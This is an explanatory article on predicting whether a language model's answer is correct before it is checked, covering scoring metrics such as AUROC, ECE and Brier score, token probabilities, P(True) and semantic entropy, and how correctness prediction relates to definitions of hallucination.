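# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct before it is checked, and why this is harder than detecting hallucination

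## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. People now use LLMs to answer questions in medicine, law, finance and most other subjects, and some of the answers are wrong. Correctness prediction means estimating, before anyone checks an answer, how likely it is to be correct. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* that most of the benefit of automation disappears if staff have to review every answer by hand. A hospital or law firm would therefore like a score that helps staff decide which answers to check. The task overlaps with detecting hallucinations. Some researchers call any wrong answer a hallucination, while others, such as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination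 Occurrence in LLMs?*, use the word only for content that the source text or the model's own knowledge does not support.

A 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and needs an antibiotic for a bladder infection. A language model is asked which of these drugs would raise her risk of bleeding the most: (A) nitrofurantoin, (B) trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, (C) cephalexin or (D) fosfomycin. The model answers B, explaining that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin. A pharmacist could confirm or reject this in a minute, but nobody has asked one yet. The task is to estimate the chance that B is right before anyone checks.

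### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

The model wrote its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picked either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, added it to the text, and repeated the process with the longer text. When it reached the answer letter, the probabilities might have been 0.85 for B, 0.08 for A, 0.05 for C and 0.02 for D, with almost nothing for any other token.

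For an answer of several tokens the probabilities multiply. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, give the standard formula for a question x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has an overall probability of 0.684, the product of the three. Software usually reports logarithms, because adding them is easier than multiplying many small numbers. Here they add up to about −0.38, and a log-probability of zero would mean full certainty.

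This number is the chance that the model writes those particular tokens, not the chance that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues distinguish the two, and the warfarin case illustrates one of their reasons. If the model had first written that nitrofurantoin is the drug that slows the breakdown of warfarin, it would almost certainly have written the letter A next, and A is wrong. *STEP* (2026), a paper on scoring answers from their reasoning steps, notes that a wrong answer can also get a high probability just because it looks plausible, and that a correct answer can get a modest one.

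The model's hidden states can also help predict whether its answer is correct. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its hidden states are the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token position. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, but a small classifier can learn to. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at the first token of each answer, and it predicted whether the answer was correct with about 75% accuracy.

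Liu and colleagues also define "before it is checked" precisely. Their classifier may use the question, the model's answer and the numbers inside the model, but not the true answer or any outside source of knowledge. True answers serve only as labels on the questions used to train the classifier. For the warfarin answer, consulting an answer key, a drug-interaction database or a pharmacist would count as checking. If the answer is a computer program, so would running it against its tests.

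### The definition, and three kinds of input

A correctness predictor, then, is any method that estimates

P(correct | available information)

for an answer that nobody has checked. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, define the thing about this broadly, so that asking the model how sure it is, fitting a classifier to its hidden states and training a second LLM to assess the first all count.

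The answer B is either right or wrong, so the 85% describes a group of answers. It is the share that are right among all answers for which the available information looks the same. Two predictors with different information place B in different groups, so they can give it different probabilities without either being mistaken.

Xiao and colleagues compare predictors that receive increasing amounts of the exchange. The most limited one receives only the question. It estimates whether the model will correctly answer a question about warfarin and antibiotics, without seeing that the model chose B. This limits how well it can predict, because it must give every answer to the same question the same score. Suppose B is right and the model, asked ten times, picks B eight times and A twice. The best question-only score is 0.8 for all ten answers, including the two wrong ones. *Language Models (Mostly)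 Know What They Know* (2022), an early and widely used study of whether models can assess their own answers, defines the target for this case as the share of sampled answers that are correct.

A predictor given the question and the final answer can do better because it can score B high and A low. One given the question and the full response can also consider whether the explanation's stated mechanism supports the chosen letter and whether the wording is hedged. Xiao and colleagues found that each addition helped, and that the phrasing of the response contributed substantially. Some predictors also have access to token probabilities or hidden states, but an outsider who can only read the text of the reply has neither.

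### Ten answers, scored and then checked

Suppose a predictor scores ten answers from one model, and someone then checks all ten. The warfarin answer is number 5. The figures are invented.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

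The model got seven out of ten answers right, so its accuracy is 0.7. This is also the base rate, the share of answers in the set that are right.

The simplest measures use a cut-off to label each answer correct or wrong. Answers that score at or above the cut-off are labelled correct, and the choice of cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. At a cut-off of 0.8, the predictor labels answers 1 to 5 correct. Four of these are true positives (TP), and answer 3, which is wrong, is a false positive (FP). The predictor labels the other five answers wrong. Answers 7 and 10 are wrong, so they are true negatives (TN), while answers 6, 8 and 9 are correct, so they are false negatives (FN).

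accuracy = (TP + TN) / all answers = (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.60

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 4 / 5 = 0.80

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 4 / 7 = 0.57

Papers use "accuracy" for both the predictor and the model. Here it means the share of the predictor's verdicts that turn out right. The model's accuracy is still 0.7.

Precision and recall also depend on whether the predictor is meant to find correct answers or errors. Agnimo and colleagues look for errors, which is just as reasonable. The predictor then flags answers 6 to 10, and two of those five are wrong, so its precision is 0.40. It catches two of the three errors, so its recall is 0.67. Because the predictor and the cut-off are the same as before, a precision of 0.80 in one paper and 0.40 in another can describe identical performance.

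Now let a system release only the answers above the cut-off and withhold the rest. Two further quantities describe the result. The definitions come from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) applies them to question answering:

coverage = released answers / all answers = 5 / 10 = 0.50

selective risk = wrong released answers / released answers = 1 / 5 = 0.20

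Selective risk is one minus precision when "correct" is the positive class. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 releases nine answers, two of them wrong, for a coverage of 0.90 and a risk of 0.22. Risk usually falls as coverage falls, but not always. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 releases only four answers, but the risk rises to 0.25 because one of them, answer 3, is a confident mistake. The risk-coverage curve, which plots risk at every level of coverage, shows these increases.

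In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and used the probability of the answer letter as the score. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. At the cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones passed, which implies a coverage of about 72%. Of the answers that passed, 98% were right, a selective risk of about 2%.

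### Ranking and calibration

AUROC needs no cut-off. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a curve that plots the share of right answers passing against the share of wrong answers passing as the cut-off moves. The area has a much friendlier meaning than the name. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

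AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Seven right and three wrong answers can be paired in 21 ways, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. Two right answers score higher than wrong answer 3, five score higher than wrong answer 7, and all seven score higher than wrong answer 10. The right answer therefore scores higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

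*Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance in the Polish Vascular Surgery Specialty* lists the model's exam answers alongside the official ones and the model's reported confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the first ten answers are wrong, and the model gave all four a confidence of 5. It also gave a 5 to five of the six right answers and a 4 to the sixth. Of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, 20 are tied, and in the other four the wrong answer has the higher confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.42. Ten answers are far too few to support a conclusion, but the study also found no strong association between confidence and correctness across all 120 questions.

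AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Whether a score of 0.9 means anything like 90% is a matter of calibration. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | score = p) = p

Few answers share exactly the same score, so in practice researchers sort the answers into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

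ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average score|

With five bins of equal width, the lowest is empty and the other four look like this:

| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1–5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6–8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.033 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
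| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

The weighted gaps are 0.06, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.15.

An ECE means little without the binning scheme and the number of answers behind it. The same scores have an ECE of 0.25 with ten bins and 0.33 with a separate bin for each answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses a nine-item example to show how doubling the number of bins leaves some bins with one item and others with none. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which the true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds and a predictor reports every one exactly. Because all its scores differ, each answer is alone in its bin with an outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least one third. A predictor that gives 0.5 every time has almost no measured error on a large sample.

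The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × sum of (score − outcome)²

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.19, and lower is better. Nearly half of the total comes from answer 3, because squaring the error makes the penalty for a confident mistake large. Ranking and calibration both affect the Brier score, so it is a decent overall measure, but a bad score doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

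### Predictors that look better or worse than they are

Here are the same ten answers with four sets of scores. The first set comes from the invented predictor, and the other three are deliberately silly. ECE uses the five bins.

| Scores | Accuracy at cut-off 0.5 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented predictor | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 for every answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
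| 0.7 for every answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a predictor that calls every answer correct has an accuracy of 0.7, a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. It catches no errors, and because it gives every answer the same score, its AUROC is 0.5. *Predicting LLM Correctness in Prosthodontics Using Metadata and Hallucination Signals* (Susanto, Pranawiyana et al., 2025) uses this predictor as the baseline in a study of a 98-question dental exam, where its accuracy was 74.49% when GPT-4o gave only the letter of its answer. The baseline's accuracy rises with the model's, so it would be 95% accurate for a model that is right 95% of the time, but it still couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

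So a predictor's accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison. The 75% that Liu and colleagues report is an example. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, predicting that every LLaMA 3 8B answer was correct gave an accuracy of 69.9%, and the best hidden-state classifier reached 75.9%, a gain of six points. For Qwen 2.5 7B the two figures were 56.7% and 78.2%, a gain of 21.5 points. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaMA 3 8B for its confidence before it answered, the resulting predictions were 69.9% accurate, the same as the baseline. (Qwen 2.5 3B got most of the questions wrong, so its baseline is to predict that every answer is wrong.) A predictor that falls below the baseline can still be useful. At the cut-off of 0.8, the invented predictor had an accuracy of only 0.60, but the answers it predicted to be correct were right more often than the model's answers in general.

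Giving all ten answers the base rate as their score makes the ECE zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. The answers all land in one bin, where the average score and the share right are both 0.7. The woman's doctor would learn that the model is right 70% of the time, but nothing specific to its answer about warfarin. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced a real image classifier's confidence on 40,000 test images with one constant, estimated from 10,000 others. On a scale where 100 is the maximum, ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18. Temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting confidence, only reduced it to 2.59. The Brier score, for which higher is worse, rose from 22.73 to 27.51 when the constant was used. Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known before their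 own, replacing all the scores with their average never makes the error larger.

The last row of the table fails in the opposite way. It ranks the answers perfectly, and a cut-off of 0.95 would release all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. But anyone who takes the scores at face value will expect nine in ten of the answers marked 0.90 to be right, and none of them are. Its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 0.7, which scores every answer the same. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a more extreme example, with scores slightly above 0.5 for one group and slightly below for the other, and concludes that calibration and the ability to discriminate are fully independent.

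Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some checked answers, one can remap the scores, in this example by turning 0.99 into 1 and 0.90 into 0. A remapping that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC. Ma and colleagues found that one such method often worked with as few as 50 checked examples on mathematics problems, though the mapping did not always carry over to another dataset or model. Remapping cannot make a constant score rank answers, because every answer would still get the same score. AUROC is therefore more useful for deciding which answers a person should look at, while ECE matters when somebody will read the score as a probability.

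Real predictors show the same split between AUROC and calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, scored several models' answers by their token probabilities. On a set of common-sense questions, Gemma 3 12B and GLM-4 9B had almost the same AUROC, 0.820 and 0.833, but calibration errors of 0.200 and 0.025. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared more than ten methods on reasoning problems from medicine, law, finance and other fields. The best AUROC was 0.672 and the best ECE was 0.148, but no method achieved both. The invented predictor, at 0.67 and 0.15, would have roughly matched the best score on each measure, which gives some idea of how hard the problem is.

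Recent papers tend to report several measures together. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), for example, reports ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC because weak predictors can have a low ECE. The Brier score also needs a baseline, which is the score of a predictor that always gives the base rate as its probability. That score is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.21 when the base rate is 0.7. Bentegeac and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.09 for GPT-4o's token probabilities, but the model was right 89% of the time, so always predicting 0.89 would have scored 0.098. The token probabilities ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but as estimates of the chance that an answer was correct, they were barely better than the model's average accuracy.

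## How a wrong answer differs from a hallucination

An answer is wrong if it disagrees with the facts. It is unsupported if nothing backs it up, either in a document the user supplied or in the model's training text. An answer can have either fault, both or neither. Researchers use "hallucination" for either fault, so whether wrong answers are harder to catch than hallucinations depends a good deal on how they define the word.

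Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use the example of a document that gives 2001 as the year Google started. The real year is 1998. Suppose that the same document names the founders correctly, and that a model answers questions about the company with the document in front of it. Its answers could fall into any of four groups:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports it | "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google." | "Google started in 2001." |
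| The document does not support it | "Google started in 1998." | "Google started in 2004." |

The founders and 2004 are uncontroversial cases, but 2001 and 1998 are harder to classify. An answer of 2001 is faithful to the document but repeats its mistake. A detector that compares answers with the document should let it through, leaving the user with the wrong date. An answer of 1998 is true but contradicts the document, so the same detector should flag it.

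A statement can be unsupported without contradicting anything. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text doesn't mention the date, which may well be accurate.

The answer 1998 is correct if the user wants to know when Google started, and incorrect if the user wants to know which year the document gives. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the designers of every hallucination test have to decide what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source takes priority when two disagree, and that they usually don't state these choices. In the paper's example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and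 has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might call it a good answer.

The answer about the woman on warfarin should be judged by the medical facts, even if a source contradicts them. If an out-of-date hospital leaflet named nitrofurantoin as the most dangerous choice, a model that answered A from the leaflet would be wrong even though it was faithful to its source.

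### Separating hallucination from factuality

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, make the strongest case for keeping the two ideas apart. They define factuality as correctness measured against established sources of verification. Hallucination, for them, is inconsistency with what the model had access to, and it comes in two types:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. If a document puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, although it is true.
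- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Bang and colleagues asked models about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A model that praises its collection of novels is hallucinating in this sense.

An answer can also be false without being a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer that the most recent Summer Olympics were the Tokyo games of 2021. This was wrong by the time of the study, but it is consistent with the model's training data, so Bang and colleagues count it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They treat controversial statements the same way as long as something in the training data supports them. By this rule, a model that picked nitrofurantoin because its training text contained that mistake would not be hallucinating.

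One argument for separating factuality from hallucination is that judging whether an answer is factual requires an outside authority on what is true, which people may dispute, whereas judging whether it is hallucinated requires only the input and the training data. The remedies also differ. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but this adds nothing to what it knows, while giving it relevant documents can make its answers more factual.

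Bang and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the general distinction. The first, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), doesn't really make the argument about an outside authority. It calls factually false statements hallucinations, and it lists unfaithfulness to the input and factual error as two types of hallucination. Its closest point to that argument is that accurate reference answers are expensive to maintain and go out of date. The second, *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), defines the factuality problem as the production of content inconsistent with established facts, which at least implies that somebody has to establish those facts.

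The argument is sound as far as it goes, but hard to put into practice. Companies rarely publish their training data, and no one can read all of it to check whether it supports an answer. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. One of their tests generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and counts every incorrect or unverifiable answer as a hallucination. GPT-4o declined about 4% of the questions, and 45% of the answers it did give counted as hallucinations. The test again relies on an outside authority, Wikipedia, so a correctness predictor tested on those answers would have almost exactly the same targets as a hallucination detector.

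### When every wrong answer counts

Many papers never make the separation. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a formal definition from earlier work on computability. It assumes a function f that gives the one correct output for every input s. A model h hallucinates if, however much training it has had, there is some input for which

h(s) ≠ f(s)

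This definition counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, regardless of support. Under it, detecting hallucinations and predicting correctness are the same task with opposite labels.

In the dental exam study, Susanto and colleagues likewise use "hallucinated" to mean "factually incorrect", but they also describe correctness prediction as a separate and neglected problem. These positions are inconsistent, because if the two terms mean the same thing, a method that detects hallucinations already predicts correctness, even if it does so badly.

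Other definitions are broader still. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts content as hallucination if it is factually incorrect or if the context does not support it, and Alansari and Luqman also require only one of these conditions. Under these definitions, every wrong answer is a hallucination, and so is a correct manuscript date that the context does not support. This makes hallucination detection a broader task than predicting whether an answer is correct.

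Some researchers do try to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. *HalluScore* (2026), another benchmark, reserves "hallucination" for unsupported real-world facts and calls any other incorrect output an "error". Liu, Gangal and colleagues exclude cases in which a model has an accurate picture of its situation but chooses a bad plan. Under their definition, a model operating a web page hallucinates if it tries to click a button that isn't there, but not if it identifies the buttons correctly and presses the wrong one. Neither exception helps much in separating errors from hallucinations on plain factual questions. Liu, Gangal and colleagues count a wrong Nobel Prize winner as a hallucination because the claim is false, and the wrong antibiotic would count for the same reason.

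### Hallucination as confident error

"It's nitrofurantoin" and "It may be nitrofurantoin, but I'm not sure" name the same wrong drug, but only the hedged answer gives the doctor a reason to call a pharmacist. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual way of evaluating hallucinations for ignoring this difference. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the wording expresses no uncertainty. They put "I don't know" and hedged guesses in a separate category, expressed uncertainty.

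They then divide wrong answers with what they call a re-elicitation test, which amounts to asking again in other words. The model first answers the original question. If it gets the answer wrong, the researchers try up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for how the model picks its tokens, without adding any hints. The results determine the label:

- If any version produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
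- If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an expression of uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty.
- If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. Applied to language models, a semantic illusion is meant to be an error about something the model can recall under the right wording, while a confabulation is an error about something it never learned or cannot recall.

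The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. Adding more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

One right answer is weak evidence of knowledge, though. On the typical semantic-illusion question, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't reveal the answer, but a model can also guess. With four options, as in the warfarin question, random guessing on ten versions would produce at least one right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Lucky guesses are much rarer on the short-answer trivia and factual questions that Kim and colleagues used. The test also cannot replace a correctness predictor, because assigning a label requires the true answer.

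Kim and colleagues looked at how other researchers use the word, too. They collected 91 papers about text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
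| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The sorting involves some judgement. *HalluLens* is under "any factual error", which its text explicitly rejects but its Wikipedia test more or less adopts.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but that probably doesn't account for such a large gap.

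### What existing detectors catch

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using the same two models. They gave the methods only the original questions. They labelled the wrong answers twice, once using instructions that only asked for an answer and once with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". Here are the results for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates. Higher scores indicate a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination, and a miss is a wrong answer that the detector fails to flag.

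| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Expressed uncertainty gets the highest scores and the fewest misses under both schemes. Across all 14 methods, it is flagged more often than either kind of confident error. This is a failure by the definition Kim and colleagues propose, because the detectors respond most strongly to something that isn't a hallucination. For a correctness predictor it is good behaviour, because neither "I don't know" nor a hedged wrong answer is correct.

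In the last row, the detectors miss half of the confabulations, but this figure covers only 4% of the wrong answers and varies widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Without the invitation, the detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions. Miss rates also leave out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

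The labels complicate this further, because a question goes into the "expressed uncertainty" column if the model hedges on any version of it, even if its original answer was confident. Adding the invitation to admit uncertainty moved most of the confabulations into that column, but the detectors still saw only the original question. Some of what they flagged there may therefore have been confident wrong answers to questions on which the model would have admitted uncertainty if invited to. Detecting those answers would be useful, and would make the results less damning than they first appear.

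Detectors that rely on the wording of the answer were best at catching expressed uncertainty and worst at catching confabulations, as expected, since confabulations contain no hedging. Among the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model, such as its hidden states, worked best for catching confabulations. This is some evidence that a confident wrong answer can leave traces inside the model that don't appear in its text, but it comes from only two fairly small models.

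### What "harder" could mean

The claim that wrong answers are harder to catch than hallucinations could mean that there are more kinds of error to catch, that there is no source text to compare the answer with, or that the available signals are weaker.

Whether a correctness predictor must catch more kinds of error than a hallucination detector depends on the definition of hallucination. If a hallucination is any wrong answer, both must catch the same errors. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a correctness predictor must catch every hallucination and also hedged errors. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, neither task contains the other, because a correctness predictor must also catch outdated facts and mistakes copied from the document or the training data, but can ignore true statements that lack support.

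Including more kinds of error doesn't necessarily worsen results, because the added errors may be easy to detect. The lower half of the table allows a rough check. If we weight the miss rates by the share of each kind, the seven detectors miss about 37% of the confident errors, and about 35% when answers labelled as expressed uncertainty are included. On these numbers, the broader task is very slightly easier.

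A correctness predictor can lack a source text to compare the answer with, partly because by definition it can't look anything up, and partly because a question like the one about warfarin often comes without a document. A detector of intrinsic hallucinations always has the input to compare with. A detector of extrinsic hallucinations is no better off than the correctness predictor, because it can't search the training data.

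A source text does not always make detection easier in practice. Hajji and colleagues tested several detection methods on six open models. One was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how far they differ in meaning. It worked well on extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones, the kind for which a source text is available. A likely reason is that a model can ignore the document in the same way every time. If it answers 1998 in all ten samples when the document gives 2001, the answers don't differ and semantic entropy misses the error. Methods that measured the model's attention to the input did better on intrinsic hallucinations. A source text helps only if the detector uses it, and if the source is wrong, a detector that relies on it will accept answers that repeat the error.

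Only experiments can show whether the signals are weaker. A fair test would take one model, divide its wrong answers into those that its training text supports and those that it doesn't, and measure how well the same predictor separates each group from the same right answers. The results from Kim and colleagues don't settle this, because their labels record whether rephrasing corrects an answer, and an error that persists could come from either a gap in the training data or a falsehood that the model learned there. Learned falsehoods could plausibly be hard to catch, since a model may state them as confidently as facts, and Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty-based methods often miss errors made with high confidence. But a model can also be confident about something it has invented, so this alone doesn't show that supported errors are harder to catch than unsupported ones.

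## Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

The simplest correctness predictors use only the model's output: the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, its answers when asked the same question again, or its stated confidence. These signals don't require a source text or a trained classifier, so many hallucination detectors use them too. How well they predict correctness varies a lot, and a signal that works on one kind of model can be nearly useless on another.

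### Sequence probability

Sequence probability is the chance that the model writes the whole answer, token by token. Agnimo and colleagues use its natural logarithm, with the minus sign removed, as an uncertainty score, so a probability of 0.684 becomes a score of 0.38. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. However, many companies don't reveal these probabilities to users.

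Longer answers get lower overall probabilities even when each token is equally probable. An answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has an overall probability of 0.59, while an answer of fifty such tokens has 0.005. Dividing the negative log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect, and both answers then score 0.105, where lower scores indicate more certainty. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a fifty-token explanation names the drug with a probability of 0.2, and every other token has a probability of 0.99. Its average score is 0.042, which looks more certain than the 0.051 of an explanation whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95.

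Token probabilities can also understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. For example, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is also called co-trimoxazole and Bactrim. If the model gives the three names probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, it has put a total of 0.9 on one drug, but no single name gets more than 0.4.

A multiple-choice question avoids both problems because the answer is one letter, but the model may not start its response with that letter. Suppose the probability of B is 0.34, the probabilities of the other three letters total 0.04, and most of the rest goes to "The", as in "The answer is B". Xie and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options, which here gives 0.34 / 0.38, or about 0.89. On classification tasks, this raised AUROC by up to 33% over the raw probability.

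No amount of rescaling helps when the model has learned something false and gives it a high probability.

### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True). After the model answers a question, it receives the question and its proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to the token "True". The verdict is a single token regardless of the answer's length or the number of ways to word it, which mostly removes the two problems with sequence probability.

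Kadavath and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, and calibration improved a good deal as they added more. Xie and colleagues use a version without examples, which asks whether the answer is correct and allows only Yes or No:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If Yes gets 0.72 and No gets 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. On TriviaQA questions without supporting documents, this score gave an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 for five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It ranked answers respectably, but its calibration was much worse, with errors from 0.18 to 0.41. GLM-4 9B's option probabilities were well calibrated on common-sense questions, but its calibration error was 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers. So it makes little sense to call a model well calibrated without naming the signal and the task.

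The scores tended to cluster near zero or one. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which most developers now use as the last stage of training. In ordinary training on text, a model does best when its probabilities match the data, so if 70% of texts continue in one way, the ideal probability for that continuation is 0.7. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of responses that earn high rewards, and nothing in the procedure stops it at 0.7.

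They tested this on Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Another round of ordinary training, on correct answers that included the model's own, raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning on the same data made the confidence scores less reliable, and so did training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The experiment supports the explanation, but the training data covered all seven test tasks and the self-evaluation questions, so the gain on an unfamiliar task could be much smaller.

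A deeper weakness is that the model checks its answer with the same knowledge that produced it. A model that learned the wrong fact about nitrofurantoin will choose A and then probably confirm it.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sampling has to include some randomness, since a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer every time. Agnimo and colleagues draw ten answers using the model's unmodified probabilities. They then put two answers in the same group if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other, as it should for "Co-trimoxazole" and "Bactrim", two names for the same drug.

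Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over these groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (Some versions weight the answers by their sequence probabilities instead of counting them.) Suppose the ten answers about warfarin name trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole eight times, nitrofurantoin once and cephalexin once:

SE = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 ≈ 0.64

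Entropy is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten name the same drug, they form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. This holds even if the drug is the wrong one, nitrofurantoin. A wrong answer that the model repeats every time is a self-consistent error, and semantic entropy cannot detect it, however many samples one draws.

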